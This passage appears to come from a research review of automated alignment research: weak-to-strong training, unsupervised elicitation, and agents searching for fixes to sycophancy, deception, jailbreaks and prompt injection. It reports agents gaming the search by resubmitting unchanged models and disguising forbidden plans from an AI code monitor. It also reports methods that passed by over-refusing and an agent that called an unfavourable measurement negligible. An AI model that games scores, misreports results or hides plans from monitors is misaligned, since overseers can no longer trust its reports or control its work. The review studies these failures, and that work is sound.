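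A more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer command sequences, and required the method to recognize malicious ones. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one (0.5 is chance). When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those examples, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Results were already poor with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a shorter account, attributes this to other salient features such as length.

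**Questions with no factual answer.** The last test used a 70-billion-parameter model and a dataset that mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the total variance in a method's scores came from variance within the mathematics, giving both parts of the dataset equal weight. The result is 50% if the scores have the same distribution on both parts, and 80% if the averages are equal but the mathematics scores have four times the variance. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60% on this measure. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking the politically liberal answers as correct.

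No technique was reliable on all three challenges. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that none was reliable on any of them. For imbalance, that claim is fair only if a method must work with both sizes of model, because the easy-to-hard probe did well with the larger model. Ensembles and combined training sometimes helped but fixed none of the problems.

### How far this applies to weak-to-strong training

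Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that fine-tunes a student, so they did not test weak-to-strong training. They note that some weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques they did test, but applying their results to the agents' 0.93 method is still an inference. That method starts from CCS but also uses weak labels and trains the whole student, either of which could correct a bad probe.

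The method's steps suggest that it could fail when the probe finds a feature unrelated to quality. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of pairs and the probe has found reply length, which in this dataset has nothing to do with quality. The method mostly trains on examples where the probe and the supervisor's weak label agree. If the supervisor's errors are also unrelated to length, those labels are still right only 60% of the time, but nearly all of them now favour the longer reply (or nearly all the shorter one, depending on the probe's sign). A student can fit them almost perfectly by learning length, but it would then be right only half the time, which is worse than its supervisor.

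A researcher could detect this particular failure without correct labels by measuring how often the probe agrees with the supervisor. A probe that was right on 80% of pairs would agree with the supervisor on 56% of them if their errors were independent, while a length probe would agree on 50%. With 1,000 pairs, that difference is nearly four standard errors. But if the supervisor also tends to prefer longer replies, it will agree with the length probe more often, and the length probe will wrongly pass the check.

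In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested weak-to-strong training itself on data where a misleading feature matches the right answer in all but a minority of examples. In their theory, the student always improves on the supervisor, given enough weak labels, if this minority is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and may disappear. Experiments on several benchmarks agreed with the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved results, though this presumably works only while the student's confidence follows the right answer more than the misleading feature.

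*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the data changes, often leaving the student worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it trains the student. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. That weighting is reassuring, but accuracy is not quite the right test of it, since Li and Cai showed that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher.

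These results raise the same worry about misleading data in weak-to-strong training, although a misleading feature does not always prevent a gain. The outcome depends partly on how the training data differs from the data the supervisor learned from.

### Silent failures

Canavan and colleagues noticed the failures in their experiments because they had correct labels to compare with. Unsupervised methods are most useful where no such labels exist. The researchers give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method follows the wrong feature, it still produces answers, often confident ones, and nobody can tell that they are wrong. The researchers call this a silent failure because it may go unnoticed until it has catastrophic results.

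Li and Cai show that such failures are sometimes unavoidable. They give two examples with identical unlabelled data and prove that, in at least one of them, any procedure without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved, which is no better than a coin flip.

Canavan and colleagues advise testing methods on data with the difficulties expected in real use. EleutherAI concluded from its own inconsistent results that even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels.

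### What a stress test adds to a PGR

Suppose two methods both reach 75% accuracy on chat preferences, where the supervisor has 60% and the ceiling student 80%, so both have a PGR of 0.75. The first judges the quality of the replies. The second always picks the longer reply, which is the better one in 75% of the test pairs. On a new test set where the longer reply is better only half the time, the second method falls to 50%, while the first should stay near 75% if its errors are unrelated to length. The new test requires correct labels, but its results are also useful for unlabelled data, where a researcher can measure how reply lengths vary and judge which method is at risk.

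Researchers can only test for a shortcut such as length if they think of it first. The Ctrl-Z data contains another possible shortcut, which Canavan and colleagues disclose in an appendix. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands and guessed otherwise would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, higher than most methods achieved. Nothing indicates that the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 this way, but the published test cannot rule it out. The April agents had used a similar shortcut when they worked out which model had written a program.

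A stress test can also find a failure without identifying its cause. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may not have detected Alice's opinion. Her sentence and the end of each contrast pair both contained "positive" or "negative", so a probe could simply have detected whether the two words matched. Giving her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would help separate the two explanations.

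Salience has the same problem. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the methods followed political leaning because it is more salient than factual accuracy, but they infer that it is more salient from the fact that the methods followed it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure how strongly a model represents each feature before running any method, then predict which feature the method will find. Burns and colleagues had proposed two possible measures: how well a model does a task when prompted, and how accurately a linear probe can read the answer from its hidden states. They still listed a good definition of salience as an open question.

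Passing a stress test is weaker evidence that a method follows the truth if the method came from a search that used the test. If an agent's score includes the result on length-balanced data, the agent will keep methods that do well on that data, but those methods may still depend on tone, formatting or something nobody has named. Canavan and colleagues similarly say that a method could do well on all of their own datasets and still fail on a real task for a reason they did not foresee.

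## Written mechanisms and component tests in the August 2026 experiment

In the August 2026 experiment, research agents had to write down why a method should work before they could test it (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents repaired ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can already measure, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training). The experiment did not study weak-to-strong training, so it had no weak supervisor and no PGR. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about weak supervision, but it is the closest existing trial of a score-maximizing search that also produces written explanations.

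### From a written proposal to a score

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model, with between two and seven billion parameters, that still had a lot of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a forum and a leaderboard. Each attempt had five steps:

1. **Choose a method.** The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and ranks a few candidates.
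2. **Write a paper.** The agent writes a short paper with a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes the text before there is any result and later posts it unchanged beside the score.
3. **Pass two checks.** One AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training data from the agent itself or a larger model. Another compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the two differ materially, or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the run.
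4. **Train.** The approved program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. **Score.** A separate evaluator tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never sees.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The share of the gap closed on each benchmark has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product, so a method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gaps scores 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below the floor scores zero.

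The evaluator also disqualifies methods that clearly damage general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. This check is loose, because a method fails only if a score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within its margin of error, but scores would be unlikely to fall under all ten methods by chance.

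### How far the fixes carried over

The table combines the search scores from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with the tests that followed.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | What was new in the held-out benchmark | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
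| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
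| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback | 2× |

The method with the highest search score outperformed the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. From the leading methods for each failure, the researchers then picked the one with the best held-out result and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to a larger model, which in four cases came from a different family, and the gain persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst moment from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The audits are the cleanest of these tests because the researchers had not used them to choose the methods.

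These transfer tests show that the fixes also work beyond the benchmarks the agents optimized. They show much less about where a fix stops working, because the researchers chose held-out benchmarks in which the failure has the same cause. For deception, they left out models that lie because someone instructs them to, since a fix for lying under pressure might not help there. Including those models could have shown where the fix stops working.

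Optimizing several benchmarks at once seems to matter. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model should treat only as data. When a team of agents optimized just one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but −12% and 2% on two others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to that benchmark's surface features. However, a chart in the first version shows that the same method closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, where the instructions reach an agent through its tools. The two benchmarks on which it failed both come from one online game, whose attacks may work differently from instructions hidden in documents and tool output. The researchers did not test this.

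The evidence from jailbreaks is clearer. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark and succeeded. On three benchmarks that a team had not optimized, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Many methods also relied on a shortcut, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and added a separate check for excessive refusal in advance. On HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed the check closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. The same shortcut accounted for most rejections when agents spent a week repairing ten failures at once in two much larger models.

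### When benchmark scores and audits disagree

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, the median method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the median method improved the audit score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell a plateau from slow progress. If it is a plateau, the gains between the median method and the winner were mostly in benchmark scores alone.

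In a small test of novelty, the agents repeated the search on two failures with a judge model that rejected any idea it did not find surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best method from the filtered search closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without the filter, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both searches reached 41%, but the method from the filtered search was far safer in the audit. The benchmark score would not have picked the safer method in either case. There was only one filtered run per failure, so the results show that the benchmark and the audit can rank methods differently, but not how often they do.

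In another trial, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This differs from weak-to-strong training because the audit, rather than Sonnet 5's own labels, determined which attempts succeeded. The audit was also used to choose the winning attempt, so part of the 65% may be specific to that audit.

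### What a frozen paper establishes

The winning method for deception is called Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing. Before this training, the model, Gemma-2-2B, answers a factual question correctly when the question is neutral, but it may repeat a falsehood if the prompt adds pressure or already contains the false statement. The method trains the model to give its neutral answer in all these situations. It also uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. According to the agent's paper, the prompts differ only in truth, so the model has to respond to truth instead of contradicting anything a user adds.

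The system froze this explanation before training, so the agent could not have invented it to fit the final score. This is an improvement on the April experiment, where the explanations came after the results. Checking the paper against the code gives some assurance that the paper describes the program that ran.

Neither safeguard tests whether the explanation is true of the trained model. The deception paper has a gap that comparing it with the code would not expose. Its true and false statements come from lists of only 50 facts, such as capitals and currencies, and a fixed rule generates the false versions, so the model could memorize which statements to correct. Planting statements on subjects outside the lists would help to distinguish memorization from the agent's explanation. The pairs of true and false statements might also contribute little, since they belong to just two of six groups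 of training examples. The best human proposal for deception had the same core idea of training the model towards its own honest answers. Removing the true half of each pair would test the agent's explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the model should start to "correct" statements that were already true.

Choosing the winner by score doesn't test its explanation either. Most failures had 150 or more methods, each with its own paper, so the top-scoring method would have a frozen explanation even if every explanation were wrong. A high score supports an explanation only if the method would probably have scored lower had the explanation been false. The papers don't address this. Agents are asked to explain why a method should work and told not to claim an outcome, but they don't have to include an ablation or predict where the method will fail. In a sample paper on sycophancy, the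 agent expects the training to transfer to unseen questions, which would be true of any successful method.

Freezing also protects against hindsight less than it appears to, because each paper is written before its own method is scored but after every earlier attempt on the leaderboard has been. By the hundredth attempt, an agent may be explaining why a very similar method already scored well, then freezing that explanation and testing a small variation. The explanation is formally a prediction, but it rests mostly on earlier results.

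Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgment, determine whether a fix works. They contrast it with the kind of research discussed in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), where people cannot easily check the output and mistakes may go unnoticed. This is a reasonable defence of the scores, but not of the explanations, which no benchmark grades. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also warns that AI systems with shared weights and training may make correlated errors. The monitor that checks the code against the rules is another copy of Opus 4.8, so an agent and a monitor could both accept the same faulty reasoning.

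### Ablating the search and ablating a method

The researchers ran component tests on the search itself. In one set they removed resources that the agents use, and in another they limited the kinds of method the agents could propose. All the runs concerned sycophancy in the same small Qwen model.

| Change to the search | Gap closed after about 150 methods |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
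| No internet access and no literature review | 20.7% |
| No internet access, literature review kept | 29.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 2.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 16.5% |

The first four rows, which are about how agents find methods, suggest that a forum and a literature review help, while internet access adds little once a review exists. However, each row is a single run, and the researchers report that repeating a condition changes the result by more than these rows differ from each other, so they call the ordering suggestive.

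The last three rows come closer to explaining what works. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Self-distillation trains it to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, which might be given the same question without the user's opinion. Agents that could use any permitted data but only supervised fine-tuning closed 2.9% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation as well raised this to 16.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters and the data does not. Training set size also had almost no correlation with the score in seven of the ten main searches.

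This is useful evidence for self-distillation, though the geometric mean exaggerates the contrast. By the end of the full runs, the two searches limited to supervised fine-tuning had closed 41% and 37% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback, compared with 68% for the unrestricted search. On a benchmark of advice about personal conflicts, they had closed less than 2%, compared with 33% for the unrestricted search, which pulled down their overall scores. The researchers did not run the held-out benchmark or the audits on these methods.

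The unrestricted search's best method combined self-distillation with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states. Steering pushed the frozen copy away from sycophancy, giving the model better answers to match. The researchers infer that self-distillation supplies most of the gain and steering much of the rest. But they base this on a comparison between the winners of two separate searches, which may also differ in data, settings and luck. The difference of about seven points is no larger than the differences they decline to interpret in the first four rows. An ablation would rerun the method without steering, keeping everything else unchanged, over several random seeds. The researchers do not report such a test for any of the ten winning methods.

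### Similar methods and growing complexity

On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. A familiar technique is easier to understand than a new one because other people have studied it. But a search that almost always uses one technique offers little evidence about whether that technique is better than the alternatives or which of its details matter. Agents did switch from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, when preference optimization scored better.

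Claude Sonnet 5 rated each method's complexity from 1 to 100 based on its paper. Complexity rose during every search, whereas in the April experiment it had levelled off. More complex methods tended to have higher scores, but this doesn't show that the extra parts caused them. Later agents can learn from more previous results, so their methods tend to score higher, and they also tend to add parts to methods already on the leaderboard. When the researchers compared methods from the same stage of a search, the correlation weakened or reversed. Some of the added parts may therefore do nothing, but this too is only a correlation and cannot identify which ones.

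### Attempts to cheat

After the searches, a monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became a reported method. In ten cases agents copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some did both).

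The last group is small but matters for written explanations. One agent wanted to imitate a sycophancy benchmark and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". An agent needs the monitors' approval before it can train, so it has a reason to describe a method in acceptable terms even when the description is misleading. The true number of attempts may be higher than 39, because the monitor relies partly on what agents reveal in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, but does not assume that it will do so with future models.

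### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers implemented each proposal and trained it with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%.

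Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap under the scoring rule, which gave zero to a proposal that improved two benchmarks but not a third. An agent with such a proposal could see its result on each benchmark and try again. The agents' score is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies might have had stronger incentives and more time and resources to develop better ideas.

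Reward hacking lowers the 6.4-hour average, because every human idea scored zero there and the agents were ahead almost at once. On the four failures where an acceptable human idea scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. For five agents, that is about 43 agent-hours, or roughly $170 in model fees at the paper's rate of $4 an hour, excluding computing costs. One person's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents are therefore cheap, but on these four failures their first methods were not better than the best human idea, and they overtook it by trying many more methods.

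The researchers also tried giving agents a human idea as a starting point, and 30 runs with such an idea produced similar results to 30 runs without one. In a separate test on jailbreaks, five agents that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods. The finding concerns who sets the initial direction. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a survey of the human literature.

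## Requiring a mechanistic hypothesis with every score

In the August 2026 experiment, agents had to write an explanation before each test, but the explanation did not have to include anything that could prove it wrong. Researchers could adopt a stricter rule. Anyone who reports a PGR, whether a person or a research agent, would also have to report five other things:

1. **The signal.** The information that makes the method work, and where it comes from.
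2. **The conditions.** What has to be true of the models and the data for that signal to exist.
3. **A predicted failure.** A kind of data or model on which the method should lose its gain, written down before anyone tries it.
4. **An ablation that could refute the hypothesis.** The change to make, and the result that would show the hypothesis to be wrong.
5. **All the results.** Every prediction and ablation, including those that went against the hypothesis.

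The conditions matter most where there are no hidden labels, because a researcher can still check some of them, such as how confident the strong model is. Reporting every result should take agents little effort. As Wen and colleagues point out, people usually publish only what worked, whereas an agent's logs record each failed attempt by default.

Parts of this idea are older than research agents. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change produced the gain. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that anyone planning to train a safe AI system should write a "training story", which explains what kind of model the training should produce and why. Like the rule above, a training story requires people to state how they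 expect training to work, though it is about the finished model rather than a method and its score.

### An illustration: EM Posterior

The table gives an example of the five parts for EM Posterior, the method that uses the strong model's untrained answers to correct weak labels. Wen and colleagues did not write the example, and the threshold in the fourth row is arbitrary.

| Part | Entry for EM Posterior |
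|---|---|
| Signal | The strong model's answers before fine-tuning, which reveal weak labels that are probably wrong |
| Conditions | Those answers are better than chance and fairly confident, and their mistakes differ from the supervisor's |
| Predicted failure | No gain over plain training where the untrained answers are close to 50/50, and a loss where they are confident but right only half the time |
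| Refuting ablation | Give each example the strong model's margins from another example, chosen at random. The hypothesis is wrong if PGR stays above 0.39, half the original 0.78 |
| Results | Every dataset, random seed and ablation, whatever the outcome |

The predicted failure follows from how the method estimates the supervisor's error rates. It picks the true and false positive rates that best account for the observed share of A labels, given the strong model's prior probability for A. If that prior is 0.5 for every example, only the sum of the two rates affects the fit. A perfect supervisor (1 and 0), a coin flip (0.5 and 0.5) and a supervisor that is always wrong (0 and 1) would all label half the examples A, so the method cannot distinguish them. At best, it leaves the weak labels unchanged.

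Now suppose the strong model's predictions are confident but unrelated to the truth. It gives A a probability of 0.8 on half the examples and 0.2 on the rest. The supervisor is right 60% of the time and chooses A equally often in both groups. The only rates that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, so the method treats the supervisor's labels as guesses and replaces them with the strong model's answers. Label accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. The real method lets the rates vary with four features of each example, so its results could be less clear-cut.

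Shuffling the margins creates this second case, so the hypothesis predicts that the student will perform near chance, which is a much stronger prediction than a somewhat lower score. If PGR stayed near 0.78, the gain would have to come from something else, such as the softened labels or the repeated rounds of training.

A researcher can measure the margins without any correct labels. They were very small on Claude Sonnet 4, so someone who had already written this table could have predicted the failed transfer before running the training. A table written afterwards is not supported by that case and would have to be tested on new datasets.

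### How well agents find and test mechanisms

Four studies published between August and October 2026 give some idea of whether research agents could meet this requirement, though none involves weak-to-strong training.

An agent would first have to propose a mechanism, and current agents are not very good at this. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks with known mechanisms. The researchers took each mechanism from a published paper, turned it into equations, and applied these to the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset to produce realistic data. An agent studied part of the data and wrote a hypothesis in ordinary language. A separate language model, the interpreter, then read only the hypothesis and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed.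 The agent had not seen the data for these comparisons.

| What the interpreter read | Correct predictions, easy tasks | Correct predictions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
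| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent's hypotheses contain real information, but on hard tasks most other agents' hypotheses did worse than a mismatched one. Missing answers explain some of this. Depending on the setup, the general-purpose agents produced a valid answer on 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers scored a missing answer as if the interpreter had read nothing.

Xie and colleagues also tried something close to the proposed rule. They told two agents to record each finding with its conditions, its evidence and what might falsify it, and to reread these notes before writing a hypothesis. On a set of 40 tasks, this raised the share of correct predictions by only about 2 percentage points. Giving the agents ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data raised it by 10 points. Keeping such notes therefore does little to improve an agent's hypotheses, though it may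 still make them easier to check.

A high score is also weak evidence that an agent understands its own result. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) gave agents 26 partly solved problems from six sciences, with four hours, one processor and an environment for running experiments. Each agent submitted an explanation and a program that implemented it. The researchers tested the program's predictions on held-out data, and two judge models decided which of 306 expert-checked insights followed from the proposed mechanism.

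| | Predictive accuracy | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

According to the abstract, the agents predict more accurately than human scientists, but none of the agents' average scores is better than the scientists'. The comparison on insights favours the scientists, because they had much longer than four hours and some of the questions came from their published findings. The comparison between the two AI models avoids this problem. The models predicted equally well but differed by 13 points on insights, so predictive accuracy alone does not show how much a mechanism explains.

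Experts who read the logs found that agents treated explaining a result as another search for a higher score. In a problem about how an animal's nervous system controls foraging, an agent adjusted synapse strengths until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted result as the mechanism. In a nuclear fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognized that one result might be a numerical artifact but did not run the experiment that would have tested this.

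Agents can also misread the tests they do run. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find where a language model represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's hidden states into separate features, in this case about 131,000. They wrote test sentences, measured which features responded, and chose one feature.

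Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for clinical symptoms and got a strong response of 70.25 from a medical history that contained none, but called this negligible in its written report. That would break the rule about reporting both favorable and unfavorable results, and a reader without the raw measurements would not have noticed. Agents sometimes did much better. While looking for the concept of a cat, Opus 5 tested a promising feature on the phrase "copycat killer" and rejected it because it responded even more strongly to that phrase than to sentences about cats.

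The best agent scored 92.91 at separating texts that express a concept from texts that do not, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts chose. The researchers also strengthened each chosen feature inside the model to see whether the concept then appeared in the model's writing. On this test, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75. A mechanistic hypothesis needs a signal that produces the behaviour, but the agents were much better at finding one that accompanies the concept.

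The most favourable evidence comes from the developers of a system built for this work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system only the main claims of 16 interpretability papers and had it design experiments to test those claims. They report that three human experts rated its work between 83% and 92% reliable on four criteria, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code.

In one case study, Mechanist investigated how the small model Pythia-1B keeps facts separate from what other people believe. Switching off one attention head (a component that moves information between words) reduced accuracy on questions about another person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on factual questions was still 0.71. Switching off three other heads reduced factual accuracy from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised belief accuracy to 1.00. Switching off random heads changed little. This is a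 good example for the ablation in the proposed rule, because the random heads rule out general damage and the opposite effects are hard to explain unless the heads play different roles.

The developers chose which case studies to present, so the examples do not show how often the system succeeds. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the system's hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, but not for whether they were true. The system revises its hypothesis or experiment until the conclusions seem reliable or its budget runs out, so a complete report would need to include the versions it abandoned. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

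### Explanations written to satisfy a judge

If agents get credit for a score only when they also explain it, they have a reason to write convincing explanations, whether or not those explanations are true. Writing one doesn't require much understanding. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* presents training stories for other people's safety proposals, and openly admits to a relatively shallow understanding of those proposals. Judges may not be able to tell true explanations from merely convincing ones. Geng and colleagues warn that their judge models may accept a confident conclusion without establishing how it follows from the mechanism, and their experts' reviews suggest that some of the automated grades were too generous.

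It is best to score a hypothesis by the predictions it produces, regardless of how well it is written. MechHypoBench does this with an interpreter that sees the hypothesis but not the data or the answers. A vague hypothesis leaves the interpreter uncertain, and a second measure heavily penalizes confident errors. On that measure, where lower is better, mismatched hypotheses, which describe the wrong mechanism, scored about 3.0, compared with about 2.0 for no hypothesis, even though the mismatched ones led to more correct answers.

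For weak-to-strong training, an interpreter could read the hypothesis and descriptions of ten new datasets, then predict which datasets the method will beat plain training on. The evaluator would then run the method on all ten. The datasets should differ in the conditions the hypothesis mentions, since EurekaBench shows that a program can predict held-out data quite well without explaining much. The predictions should also be more accurate than a constant guess, because if most methods fail on most new data, always predicting failure will usually be right.

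A method can pass even this test by luck. Someone who flips a coin for each dataset has an 11/1,024 chance, or about 1.1%, of getting at least nine of ten right. If all 150 methods from a search took the test, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 80%. If only five finalists took it, the chance is about 5%, provided the researchers chose the finalists before seeing how the predictions turned out. Limiting the rule to finalists also reduces the work from 1,500 method-dataset combinations to 50.

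A method with a clear mechanism but a slightly lower PGR may never become a finalist. Small differences between top scores may be luck, so researchers could reserve one finalist place for the simplest method that scores about as well as the winner.

### Ablations when components overlap

An ablation can give the wrong answer even when everyone is honest. Suppose a method has two components that both remove a student's preference for whichever reply comes first. It trains the student on every pair of replies in both orders, and it averages the student's answers over both orders at test time. With invented numbers, the PGRs might be:

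| | With averaging | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on both orders** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Trained on one order** | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Removing either component from the full method doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.50, so testing one removal at a time makes it seem that neither matters. If instead each component works only together with the other, removing either one lowers the score by the full 0.50, and the two losses add up to twice the real gain.

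One solution is to leave out a component once it proves unnecessary, then test the others again. In the example, the second removal would reveal the loss. The April agents' ablations avoided this mistake if the agents retested after each removal. But which component remains then depends on which one the agent tried removing first, so the result does not show that the remaining component is better than the one removed.

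Testing every combination settles the question, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five components to 4,096 for twelve. At the April experiment's rate of less than two hours per fine-tuning run, testing five components with three random seeds would take under 192 hours if each combination needed one run per seed. That is practical for a finalist after a search of 800 agent-hours, but testing every combination of twelve components is not.

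A mechanistic hypothesis can reduce the number of ablations needed. Someone who believes that the gain comes from eliminating order bias knows which two components to remove together and can predict how much the score will drop. Without a hypothesis, an agent has little basis for choosing among thousands of combinations. This is a good reason to ask for the hypothesis before the ablations.

### The cost of a fixed procedure

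The rule might also make agents worse at research, as a fixed procedure did in the development runs before the April 2026 experiment. In those runs, Wen and colleagues made agents follow a cycle: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. They never confirmed the harm at full scale, but they say it was consistent across many runs.

Their explanation partly answers the objection. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the fixed cycle sent agents straight from planning to full training. Agents without the cycle first ran quick, small experiments on the assumption and trained in full only if it held. The fixed order was the problem, and agents who could choose their own tested their hypotheses more. A rule about what an agent must submit at the end still lets it work in any order.

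Wen and colleagues also argue that a search that looks only at PGR wastes information. If an idea fails because training became unstable, such a search may abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can correct the settings and try again. Asking why a method failed may therefore help the search as well as the people who later read about it.

A more controlled study also favours flexibility. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning problems, with the same language model, code editor and budget of 100 steps. A simple agent that kept any change that improved the score had an average improvement of 0.192, and the most elaborate agent, which explored a tree of alternatives, had 0.193. An agent that started with the simple strategy and branched out only when it got stuck had 0.208. The differences are small, and none of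 these agents had to explain its methods, so the study doesn't measure how much the proposed rule would hinder a search. The agents in the August 2026 experiment did write a paper before every attempt and still got high scores, but only a matching search without the papers would show how much the writing slowed them down.

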